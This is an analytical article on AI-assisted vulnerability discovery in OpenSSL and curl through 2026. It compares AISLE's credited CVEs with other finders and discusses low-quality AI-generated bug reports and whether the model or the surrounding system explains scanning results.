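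Duplicate reports complicate the figure further. The April advisory credits 16 separate reports for seven vulnerabilities, including six reports of a single flaw in CMS. If the 43 are distinct CVEs and April's rate of duplication was typical of the whole year, about 98 of the 400 reports, or roughly a quarter, described a real vulnerability. The January release had only 13 initial reports for twelve flaws, and at that rate the share would be about 12%. Caswell's article doesn't show which estimate is closer.

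An incorrect report can take as long to handle as a correct one, or longer. An engineer can confirm a flaw by finding one way to trigger it, but rejecting a report requires being reasonably sure that no way exists, which can mean tracing every function that calls the suspect code under every configuration OpenSSL supports. OpenSSL's developers overlooked one way to trigger CVE-2025-15467 even while fixing it. A hasty rejection could leave a real vulnerability in place, which the reporter may then publish.

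If each report takes half a day to assess, which is only a guess, seventy reports a month would take 35 working days, or nearly two full-time engineers, before anyone had written a fix. Doubling the share of correct reports would add fixes to write, port and release without reducing the assessment time.

Fort acknowledged this problem in February 2026, writing that even good findings create work for maintainers. If the number of findings grows while the number of people handling them doesn't, Fort warned, the result may be burnout instead of better security. Fort also thought that the customary 90-day limit, after which researchers often publish a flaw whether or not a fix is ready, would have to change. One of AISLE's April findings took 91 days from report to release.

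A report with reproduction steps and a patch should take less time to process than a bare claim. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that understanding an issue and deciding whether it is a vulnerability takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick afterwards. If the same is true of OpenSSL, AISLE's ten patches saved less work than its checks before reporting did. The patches may still have helped the maintainers understand the flaws, because a proposed fix shows exactly what the reporter thinks is wrong.

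Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers owed outside researchers a prompt answer because those researchers supplied rare insight, but that anyone can now get similar findings from a language model. Valsorda thinks the scarce resource is now the ability to tell which findings are real, and that strangers can't help much with that because maintainers have no reason to trust their judgement. AISLE had earned some trust through earlier reports that proved correct, and that trust may be more useful to OpenSSL than any single finding.

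### Why curl stopped paying for reports

On 26 January 2026, the day before OpenSSL published AISLE's twelve findings, Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty. The programme had paid people over $100,000 for reporting 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that the rate fell below 5% from the start of 2025, largely because people were submitting worthless text from language models, or "AI slop".

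A report in Stenberg's slides shows why such reports took so long to dismiss. It was polite, confident and full of technical detail, including debugging output. But the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging output was invented. A maintainer could find this out only by looking for the function and trying to cause the crash.

Stenberg had tried milder remedies. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that curl asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg suspected that the bounty money was much of the attraction, although other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, hadn't seen a comparable rise.

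AISLE was reporting real flaws to curl in the same period, and Stenberg publicly praised its work. AI was therefore involved in both the worst reports and some of the best, and the difference was that nobody had checked the bad ones before sending them.

By autumn the problem at curl had changed. In *ignore the slop* (2026), published on 22 October, Stenberg described AI-assisted reports as usually accurate but far too wordy, and said that ignoring them would leave the project's users exposed. The volume of reports had also become harder to bear than it was under the bounty. Before the middle of the year, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. In October it received about ten a day for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026).

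Invalid AI-generated reports were still a problem for other projects. That same month, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its open-source bounty programme because invalid submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

Curl's latest response was a plan to handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from 26 October and keep only the more serious ones private. OpenSSL had made a similar change for its Low-severity issues. Working in public saves developers the effort of keeping patches hidden but alerts attackers early. Valsorda thinks the early warning matters less than it used to, since attackers can run the same models and find the flaws themselves.

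## OpenSSL's releases through 2026: who found what, and how to count it

AISLE found all twelve of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published in January 2026 and none of the eleven that it published in August. Between those dates, many more people began reporting flaws to the project, some with help from the AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the figures for each publication date, with the number of vulnerabilities credited to each finder in brackets. One vulnerability can be credited to several finders.

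| Published in 2026 | CVEs | High / Moderate / Low | Crediting AISLE | Other main finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12 | 1 / 1 / 10 | 12 | Metadust (1) |
| 13 March | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | Viktor Dukhovni of OpenSSL (1) |
| 7 April | 7 | 0 / 1 / 6 | 5 | Tencent (2), Muhammad Daffa (2), Anthropic (1), Red Hat (1) |
| 9 June | 18 | 1 / 5 / 12 | 2 | Anthropic (7), Bhabani Sankar Das (3), Calif.io with Claude (1) |
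| 5 August | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | Das (1), Zhenzhe Shao (1) |
| 13 August | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | Trail of Bits with OpenAI (1) |
| 25 August | 9 | 0 / 3 / 6 | 0 | Trail of Bits (4), Das (2) |
| 29 September | 14 | 1 / 1 / 12 | Not reported | Laurent Gaffie of Secorizon (1) |
| 18 November | 1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1 December | 16 | 0 / 3 / 13 | Not reported | Not reported |

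The credits up to August come from OpenSSL's vulnerability list and advisories. News coverage of the later releases mostly leaves out who found what, so "not reported" doesn't mean zero credits.

### From March to December

Dukhovni found and fixed the March flaw, which could make a TLS server use an older key exchange method even when both sides supported a newer one designed to resist quantum computers.

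AISLE's claim to five of the seven April vulnerabilities is correct. AISLE alone found two of them. One was a use-after-free in the code for DANE, which lets a domain's owner publish which certificate its servers should present. The other was a crash in handling lists of revoked certificates. AISLE shares credit with several other reporters for two crashes in reading encrypted CMS messages, and with Anthropic for CVE-2026-28386, a flaw in an encryption routine. OpenSSL rated all five Low. Simo Sorce of Red Hat found the only Moderate flaw in the advisory by OpenSSL (2026), which could leak leftover memory to a malicious peer.

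OpenSSL disclosed 18 vulnerabilities in June, the largest batch of the year. AISLE is credited in two, both in the checking of OCSP responses, a feature added in version 3.6. One is the double free that Wang Kenaz had reported nine days before AISLE did. Joshua Rogers of AISLE alone reported the other, a crash that affects only programs with two optional checks switched on. He wrote the fix with Daniel Kubec. AISLE is now credited for the fix in 11 of its 22 vulnerabilities, compared with 10 of 20 in April.

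June's High-severity flaw, CVE-2026-45447, is a use-after-free in PKCS#7 signature verification that could allow remote code execution in some programs. OpenSSL credits Thai Duong of the security company Calif.io, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".

OpenSSL published three advisories in August. The first two, on 5 August (OpenSSL, 2026) and 13 August (OpenSSL, 2026), each describe one Low-severity flaw that could exhaust a program's memory. OpenSSL thought neither flaw was serious enough for a new release, so most users got the fixes in the 25 August versions. Mráz's (2026) *OpenSSL Security Advisory* of 25 August covers nine more flaws and doesn't mention AISLE.

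The High-severity flaw of 29 September is in DTLS, a variant of TLS that secures internet calls, among other things. The flaw can crash a program or send pieces of its memory unencrypted to the other end of the connection. According to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026), Laurent Gaffie of Secorizon reported it on 17 August. AISLE, Calif.io and Gaffie each found one of the year's three High-severity flaws.

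Five of the other flaws published that day are in QUIC, according to the technology blog RodHat's *OpenSSL 4.0.3 patches 14 CVEs* (2026). Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists five more QUIC flaws in December. One of December's three Moderate flaws could let an attacker impersonate a server, and another lets an unauthenticated attacker exhaust a server's memory even in its default configuration.

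The November entry, CVE-2026-121481, is a buffer overflow in code that converts very large amounts of data into text. It has a CVSS score of 9.8, and Ubuntu gave it a Medium priority. Baran points out in *OpenSSL Hit by Critical 9.8 Heap Buffer Overflow Vulnerability* (2026) that using OpenSSL for encrypted connections doesn't necessarily expose a server.

The ten rows add up to 80 vulnerabilities. AISLE is credited on at least 19 of them, or 24%. If it were also credited on every vulnerability after August except Gaffie's, its total would be 49, or 61%. OpenSSL's own notices for those months would narrow that range.

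### Which vulnerabilities to divide by

AISLE's two best-known figures, "three of four" and "13 of 14", cover only vulnerabilities whose identifiers begin with CVE-2025. The 13 are the three from September 2025 and ten of the twelve from January 2026. The one AISLE didn't find is a Low-severity flaw from May 2025 in the `openssl x509` command, listed in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*.

In 2025, OpenSSL also published two vulnerabilities with 2024 identifiers: CVE-2024-13176 in January and CVE-2024-12797, rated High, in February. If vulnerabilities are counted by publication date, AISLE found three of the six from 2025.

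That figure understates AISLE's record, though, because the other three came out before August 2025, when AISLE began searching OpenSSL. From then until the end of January 2026, OpenSSL published 15 vulnerabilities, and AISLE had reported all of them. The "13 of 14" count is inconsistent because it includes a flaw from before AISLE's search and leaves out two of AISLE's January findings.

| What is counted | CVEs | Crediting AISLE | Share |
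|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers beginning with CVE-2025 | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| Published in 2025 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Published from August 2025 to January 2026 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Published from January to August 2026 | 49 | 19 | 39% |
| Published from March to August 2026 | 37 | 7 | 19% |
| Published from June to August 2026 | 29 | 2 | 7% |

All six rows are accurate, so a percentage quoted for AISLE should include the dates it covers. The 39% doesn't describe any actual period well, because it averages a month in which AISLE found everything with several in which it found little.

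Counting by software version also changes the result. Help Net Security's *OpenSSL 3.6.2 lands with eight CVE fixes* (2026) counts eight flaws, while the April advisory lists seven, because version 3.6.2 also fixed the March flaw. AISLE is credited on five of those eight. Only three of the April flaws affected the old 1.0.2 series, and AISLE is credited on all three. Its share of the same day's releases is therefore 63% for a developer using 3.6 and 100% for a bank that pays for 1.0.2 support.

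Late 2026 is harder to count because Low-severity flaws now become public before the release that contains their fixes. 面, who logs OpenSSL's vulnerabilities on a Japanese security blog, listed seven on 25 November and 16 about a week later. All seven are among the 16, so adding the two lists would count them twice. 面 listed two of the seven as Important and three as Moderate in November, but all seven as Low in December. The earlier ratings probably came from Red Hat, since OpenSSL has no "Important" level. Neither list includes the flaw with the 9.8 score.

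Some reports lead to a fix but don't count toward any of these totals. Okta's "HollowByte" report led to three pull requests, but OpenSSL treated it as a "bug or hardening" fix, according to a message on the oss-sec mailing list, and it got no CVE. The second SM2 timing leak was handled the same way at first, then received a CVE months later.

Caswell's figure of 43 CVEs published in twelve months, from the October article about OpenSSL's workload, can be used to check the table. The advisories from 30 September 2025 to 13 August 2026 contain 43 vulnerabilities, whereas twelve months ending on the article's date would contain 63. Caswell's year therefore probably ended in mid-August, and the match suggests that the table is not missing any advisory up to then.

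### When several people find the same flaw

Between 30 September 2025 and 25 August 2026, OpenSSL published 52 vulnerabilities. AISLE is credited in 22 of them and was the only finder of 17.

| OpenSSL severity | All CVEs | Crediting AISLE | AISLE the only finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Low | 38 | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 52 | 22 | 17 |

The five shared vulnerabilities differ in who reported them first. AISLE reported the January one a month before Metadust. Others reported April's two CMS crashes and June's OCSP double free before AISLE did. Six separate parties reported one of the CMS crashes to OpenSSL. It's fair to credit AISLE with finding that flaw, since OpenSSL does, but users would have received the fix without AISLE's report.

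One way to allow for this is to divide the credit equally among the parties that reported each flaw. AISLE's five shared vulnerabilities are then worth 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6, or 1.75, which brings its total to 18.75. The three methods give these shares:

- Every credit counts in full: 22 ÷ 52 = 42%
- Shared credits are divided: 18.75 ÷ 52 = 36%
- Only sole credits count: 17 ÷ 52 = 33%

The counting method matters much less than the choice of dates, though it would matter more for some of the newer finders, who share most of their credits.

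AISLE's findings don't clearly differ from the rest in severity either. OpenSSL rated 5 of AISLE's 22 vulnerabilities above Low (23%), compared with 9 of the 30 that only others found (30%). With numbers this small, rating two or three flaws differently could reverse the order.

### The new finders

Two parties reported the twelve flaws in the January release, ten reported the seven in April, and twenty reported the eighteen in June. The table lists the parties with at least three credits between March and August 2026.

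| Finder | Vulnerabilities | Only finder | Moderate or High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Gaynor, Anthropic | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| AISLE | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Bhabani Sankar Das | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trail of Bits | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Red Hat | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tencent Xuanwu Lab | 3 | 0 | 0 |

AISLE is still second on this list, even though it leaves out the company's best month.

Gaynor reported seven of the eight flaws on 16 and 17 April. All seven are mistakes in how OpenSSL applies cryptography or decides what to accept, not memory-handling errors, and most could let an attacker forge something or learn a secret. In one, a typing mistake made the program check a new root certificate (the kind from which others derive their authority) against itself instead of the old one. Gaynor also co-wrote two of the fixes, and Red Hat's developers based two others on Gaynor's recommendations.

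OpenSSL credits Gaynor by name and employer without mentioning a model, but its entry for Duong names Claude as a collaborator. Three of Trail of Bits' five credits include the phrase "in collaboration with OpenAI", all for reports that Filipe Casal sent on 25 June. The other two, for reports from the following two weeks, omit it. These phrases are no more informative about how the work was divided than "Aisle Research" is.

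The report dates suggest that some of the searching was automated. Gaynor's seven reports in two days and Casal's three in one day resemble AISLE's seven in nine days the previous December. A person reading code would normally find flaws at irregular intervals, although they could save them up and report them together.

Das, who is listed without an employer, has six credits, almost as many as AISLE for the same months, and all six are shared. Das reported three of the flaws first and the others between two days and seven weeks after someone else. The advisories don't record what tools Das used.

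University researchers also reported flaws. A group at KENTECH, a South Korean university, found a way to crash QUIC servers that have a safety check turned off, and sent a fix with the report. Other researchers came from Illinois, Waseda, Seoul and the Rochester Institute of Technology, where Billy Brumley found and fixed a flaw in the checking of encrypted messages. Amazon Web Services reported one flaw without naming anyone. Three days after the January release, Frank Buss, an individual, reported a flaw affecting every supported series.

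### Later finds in the same parts of the code

Several of these people found flaws in parts of OpenSSL where AISLE had already found one.

| Part of OpenSSL | AISLE's vulnerability, and when AISLE reported it | Later vulnerability | OpenSSL severity | First reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-based CMS decryption | CVE-2025-9230, August 2025 | CVE-2026-42766 | Low | Mayank Jangid and Kushal Khemka, 20 April 2026 |
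| Password-based CMS decryption | CVE-2025-9230, August 2025 | CVE-2026-9076 | Low | Das, 16 May 2026 |
| PBMAC1 in PKCS#12 | CVE-2025-11187, September 2025 | CVE-2026-34181 | Low | Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat, 2 March 2026 |
| AuthEnvelopedData in CMS | CVE-2025-15467, December 2025 | CVE-2026-34182 | Moderate | Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada, 12 March 2026 |
| OCB encryption | CVE-2025-69418, December 2025 | CVE-2026-45445 | Moderate | Gaynor, 16 April 2026 |
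| OCB encryption | CVE-2025-69418, December 2025 | CVE-2026-75803 | Low | Brumley, 19 July 2026 |
| PKCS#7 signature verification | CVE-2026-22796, January 2026 | CVE-2026-45447 | High | Duong, 27 April 2026 |

All seven later flaws affect versions available in autumn 2025, so they were probably present when AISLE searched. The PBMAC1 pair is the most awkward for the company. AISLE reported that OpenSSL accepted a key length that was too large, but it was Žáčik who reported that OpenSSL also accepted one that was too small. OpenSSL's developers missed the second flaw too when they fixed the upper limit in January without setting an adequate lower one.

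The PKCS#7 row matters most to users. The flaw AISLE found there in January could only crash a program, while the flaw Duong found three and a half months later is one of two rated High in the first eight months of 2026.

Similar mistakes also turned up in different code. In four of AISLE's January findings, OpenSSL used a value without first checking its type. In July 2026 Ying Dong reported another such case, CVE-2026-63076, in the code for the Certificate Management Protocol (CMP), which organisations use to request and renew certificates. The flaw affects every series since 3.0. Neither AISLE's analyzer nor the developers who fixed the January cases had reported it, although those cases involved the same kind of mistake.

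An advisory may lead people to look for more flaws in the code it describes. About six weeks after OpenSSL announced a serious flaw in the code that reads AuthEnvelopedData, Manizada reported another one there. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how many flaws AISLE misses in an average part of the library. It does show that other flaws can remain in code where AISLE has already found one.

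Later discoveries also put an upper limit on how much of the total AISLE has found. Of the 52 vulnerabilities published up to 25 August 2026, 51 affect version 3.6 or something older, and 3.6 came out in autumn 2025. AISLE has a credit in 22 of those:

Share of known flaws found by AISLE = 22 ÷ 51 ≈ 43%

That is the true positive rate in the statistical sense, except that the denominator omits flaws nobody had found by August. Including them would lower the figure unless AISLE later finds a good share of them. Gaynor, by comparison, is credited in 8 of the 51. Finding two-fifths of the known flaws is still exceptional for a single searcher, but a project that relied on AISLE alone would have missed more than half of them.

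### Why AISLE's share fell

OpenSSL published 37 flaws between March and August and at least 31 more by December, so a shortage of flaws can't be the reason. The later finds weren't mainly in new code either. Of the 30 vulnerabilities found only by others, 28 affect version 3.5, which dates from April 2025, or older series, so AISLE could have found those 28 in its first search.

More parties were certainly searching OpenSSL. The number of named finders grew, and so did the share of flaws with more than one finder, from 1 of the 15 vulnerabilities published up to January to 14 of the 37 published from March to August. When twenty parties search the same library, each will have a smaller share of the results.

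However, competition doesn't explain why AISLE's count fell from twelve to five to two to none. OpenSSL credits everyone who reports a flaw before publication, even if somebody else reported it first. For one August flaw, it credited a report that arrived only nine days before the advisory. OpenSSL had Amazon's report for 14 weeks, and would have credited AISLE for reporting the same flaw at any time in that period. Other people's success could reduce AISLE's share of the credits without reducing its number, unless they found and fixed flaws before AISLE got to them.

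The August figure by itself isn't strong evidence of a further decline. If AISLE still found or helped find one flaw in nine, as in June, and each flaw was independent of the rest, the chance that it would find none of August's eleven would be (8/9)¹¹, or about 27%. The drop from five in seven to two in eighteen is much harder to explain by chance.

Others also found different kinds of flaw. The following is a rough classification based on OpenSSL's descriptions of the 52 vulnerabilities up to August.

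| Kind of flaw | Crediting AISLE | Found only by others |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-handling error | 18 (82%) | 15 (50%) |
| Uncontrolled use of memory | 1 (5%) | 6 (20%) |
| Error in cryptography, checks or other logic | 3 (14%) | 9 (30%) |

AISLE's record leans heavily towards memory errors, which may partly explain why it didn't find the PBMAC1, AuthEnvelopedData and OCB flaws, all of which belong in the last row. Seven of the nine logic errors in the right-hand column are credited to Gaynor, so the difference between the columns is largely due to one person or to whatever tools Gaynor used.

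This can be only part of the explanation, because the others also found 15 memory errors, the kind AISLE is best at finding. All but one affect version 3.5 or older series. They include the PKCS#7 flaw and both later flaws in password-based CMS decryption.

Ten of the 30 flaws are in the code for QUIC and CMP. AISLE has no credit in CMP and only one connected with QUIC, for a function that looks up ciphers. The analyzer may do badly on network protocols with long exchanges of messages, or AISLE may hardly have looked at these two, and the advisories would be the same in either case.

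Stronger models could account for some of the newcomers' success. Anthropic or OpenAI appears in the credits for 12 of the 37 vulnerabilities from March to August, and those flaws had been in the code for months or years before anyone reported them. But OpenSSL doesn't record which model a finder used, how long it ran or what it cost. Gaynor's seven reports in April could reflect a better model, a different way of directing it, or an expert who knew which cryptographic mistakes to look for. AISLE says it uses widely available models, so better ones should have helped it too. Better models would therefore explain increased competition more easily than a drop in AISLE's findings.

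That leaves the possibility that AISLE turned to other work. No AISLE report credited in June or August was made after 30 March 2026. The company had been reporting OpenSSL flaws since August 2025, but those reports seem to have stopped, at least the ones that led to published vulnerabilities. It was still reporting flaws in curl and other projects, so the analyzer could still find them.

The count will also omit some of AISLE's work on OpenSSL, because flaws that the analyzer catches in pull requests never get a CVE. That can't explain why the analyzer missed the 28 older flaws, which had shipped before the OpenSSL Foundation adopted it.

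AISLE may have moved on to other projects, or it may have kept searching OpenSSL and found nothing more. The dates fit both explanations well. Telling them apart would require knowing when AISLE last ran a full search of OpenSSL and with which version of the analyzer, and AISLE has published neither. If it ran one in the summer of 2026, the analyzer missed at least the nine flaws that OpenSSL published on 25 August. Otherwise, those flaws aren't evidence of what the analyzer could do by then.

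## Whether the system or the underlying model explains the results

AISLE's analyzer combines language models with software that decides what they read, stages that check their answers, and people who adjust the system. Fort believes AISLE owes its lead to everything around the models. In a post about the April 2026 OpenSSL release, Fort wrote that in AI security "the moat is the system, not the model", where a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. If Fort is right, a project can defend itself with cheap models and a well-designed tool, but if the model matters more, those with access to the strongest one will be best protected.

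Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model Fort most often compares AISLE to, on the day of that release, 7 April. Anthropic restricted access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers early access, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

### Two explanations

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort divides the work into five tasks: choosing which parts of a large codebase to examine, spotting a flaw in a given piece of code, triage, writing a patch and, for an attacker, building an exploit. Fort argues that a stronger model helps much more with some of these than with others. The amount of code a budget can cover, the speed of the models and the security expertise built into the software also matter.

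In a later post, Fort compares discovery to looking for lost keys in an enormous building. One genius might guess the right room, but a hundred competent people can check them all. Suppose a cheap model notices a particular flaw in one run out of three. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of six runs catches it is

1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91%

By Fort's rough estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano costs about a hundredth as much as Mythos, so six runs would still cost much less. But repeated runs don't help if the model can't detect the flaw at all, and each extra run can add false alarms.

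Fort accepts that Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general. His claim is about finding and fixing flaws, and he doesn't say that AISLE matches Mythos at writing exploits.

Anthropic has described Mythos's security skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a penetration tester, quotes this statement and finds some support for it. Firefox's developers attributed 271 of their 423 security fixes in April 2026 to Mythos. In tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos was substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at finding flaws from source code alone. On this view, much of what a company like AISLE builds makes up for weaknesses that later models won't have.

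Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence for both views in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that serious vulnerability disclosures by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline that April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and rated severity more accurately.

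AISLE and Anthropic both use a model inside a system, so comparing them doesn't show whether the system or the model explains the results. Anthropic's set-up ranks files, runs many copies of the model in parallel, confirms crashes with a memory-error detector and filters the results. AISLE has used Anthropic's models, among others.

AISLE found its first fifteen OpenSSL vulnerabilities before Mythos, so finding them did not require a model that strong. However, the system was running on 2025 models, and nobody has shown that it would have worked with models from 2023.

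### CVE-2026-28386: one flaw, two finders

AISLE and Anthropic overlap most directly in OpenSSL on CVE-2026-28386. On recent Intel-compatible processors that support AVX-512, one of the library's encryption routines could read past the end of its data and crash the program. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low, but its score in the US vulnerability database is 9.1.

AISLE reported the bug on 6 January 2026 and wrote the fix. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March, 63 days later. Fort thinks Gaynor was "likely using Mythos", but that is a guess.

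The 63 days are the gap between the two reports, not the difference in search time. AISLE had been reporting OpenSSL flaws for 150 days when it found this one. Anthropic needed nine days if it started on 1 March, but was slower than the dates suggest if it started the previous autumn. Neither company has published when it first searched this routine, how often it ran the search or what it spent.

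OpenSSL's release schedule also affects whether more than one group reports the same flaw. OpenSSL took 91 days to disclose this flaw, which left time for a second report. If the fix had gone into the January release, Anthropic would have had nothing to report in March, and AISLE would appear to be the only finder.

Fort warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from a single shared find but calls it consistent with the thesis that the system matters more than the model. It is just as consistent with a stronger model that started later. The small overlap may be more informative. Up to August 2026, OpenSSL credited AISLE with 22 vulnerabilities and Gaynor with eight, and this is the only one they share. Because the two mostly found different flaws, the order in which they found this one is weak evidence of which would do better overall.

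### The "jagged frontier" tests

Soon after the Mythos announcement, AISLE tested whether small, cheap models could recognise two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. One was a length check that had been missing from FreeBSD's file-sharing code for 17 years. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in how the OpenBSD operating system handles network connections. Recognising the OpenBSD flaw takes careful reasoning about how very large numbers wrap around to negative ones.

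AISLE gave each model the relevant function and some background, then asked a single question about security flaws. The models had no tools and couldn't run the code. A separate test used a short Java program that looks vulnerable to a database attack but isn't, because of how it shuffles a list.

After publication, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when shown the corrected code. AISLE then tested most of the models on the corrected code and added the results.

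| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the corrected FreeBSD code as safe | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the Java code as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 runs |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D | No |
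| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ | No |

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Fort calls the frontier "jagged" because a model that does best on one security task may fail another.

The table supports that point well, but it is weaker evidence for Fort's further suggestion that small models beat large ones on the Java test. Among the more than 25 models in that test, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of them small, were right every time. Fort ran the test in May 2025 and notes that Anthropic's newer models pass it.

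The results on the corrected code also make the perfect score on FreeBSD less meaningful. Three models called the function vulnerable every time, in both its flawed and corrected versions, so their correct answers on the flawed version are not evidence that they can detect the flaw. Across all models, 13 of the 19 runs on the corrected code were false alarms. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, would produce more than 6,800 false alarms. A real scan should produce fewer, because most functions look less suspicious than a recently repaired one, but it would still need heavy filtering.

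Fort takes this as evidence for the system, since something has to remove the false alarms. But GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version, so choosing a better model would also have removed the false alarms.

### Finding the right code first

The main objection to these tests is that AISLE had already done the searching. Its question about the OpenBSD function told the models to consider how the numbers wrap around. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper limit on what the models could do in a fully autonomous scan, but argued that a good system would narrow the search in much the same way. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that many people who cited the tests ignored these limits. Bruce Schneier, who according to the essay apparently advises AISLE, used the tests as his main evidence for calling Mythos marketing hype.

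Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps to narrow the code a model is shown. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested five models on the same two flaws, eight times each. The models saw the whole file in one condition and only the faulty function in the other.

Given the whole file, the models named the FreeBSD flaw as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs and the OpenBSD flaw in 1 of 40. Given only the function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs. The OpenBSD flaw was still harder to recognise, and Gemini missed it every time.

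Semgrep says in its summary that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That overstates the FreeBSD result, where the only hint was which function to read. Semgrep didn't test Mythos either, so the experiment can't show how often Mythos would have succeeded in eight attempts. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious places and then asking a model about them, which is close to Fort's position.

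AISLE replied with nano-analyzer, the simple scanner whose code it published a week later. Fort ran it on the full 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, three times with each of six models. It found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the corrected file.

Three of those models were also in the earlier test, so their results show roughly the effect of changing the system while keeping the model the same.

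| The same three models | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Reported it again after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| One question about the function | 9 of 9 runs | 4 of 9 |
| Nano-analyzer, whole file | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The scanner missed more but raised fewer false alarms, even though it had far more code to read. This is probably the best published evidence for Fort's thesis, but it covers only three models and one flaw, and the second column doesn't count any other false findings in the file. In another outside test, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, two open models at first seemed to miss the same flaw when scanning about 50 files, but a second run changed that.

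Results also differed when the model changed and nano-analyzer stayed the same. On AISLE's CVE-2025-11187, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three of its runs and GPT-5.4-nano in one of three. With so few runs, two equally good models would produce a gap that large in GPT-5.4's favour about one time in five. Fort has not reported that nano-analyzer found the harder OpenBSD flaw.

Others have had success with public models in purpose-built workflows. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes splitting code into chunks for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to review. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports new flaws found with two Claude models and the open GLM 5.1. In that workflow, one agent keeps a log of what the others have tried and decides which to send next.

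Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* later compared Mythos with other models on one type of web flaw, in which a user can open someone else's records by changing an identifier. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, but Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others, and it was looking for many types of flaw at once. Semgrep also reports a big gap between models on their own and models inside custom software, including Semgrep's own product.

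### Six to zero on curl

Curl is a more realistic test because its maintainers judge new findings in current code. In May 2026 Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan. One of the five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities was real, and its severity was Low. He saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

Others then searched curl and found many more vulnerabilities. The June release fixed 18, four of them Medium and the rest Low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. AISLE (2026) claims credit for six of the 18.

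On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Mythos reported nothing further, and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The next day he posted the score "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". According to Fort's (2026) *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, six of those 29 reports became CVEs. All six appear in Stenberg's (2026) *curl 8.22.0*, the list of ten vulnerabilities published with the release on 2 September.

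Only three of the six reports clearly belong to the original batch. Curl's own records, *CVE-2026-80229* (2026), *CVE-2026-80230* (2026) and *CVE-2026-80231* (2026), confirm that Fort reported those three on 24 August. Fort dates the other three to 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had counted 29. AISLE may have sent a full list at first and filed some items formally later, or it may have kept searching.

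AISLE says that curl's maintainers rejected one of the 29 reports as a false alarm and treated the rest as valid minor bugs. If so, 28 of the 29 described real problems, and about one in five described a vulnerability.

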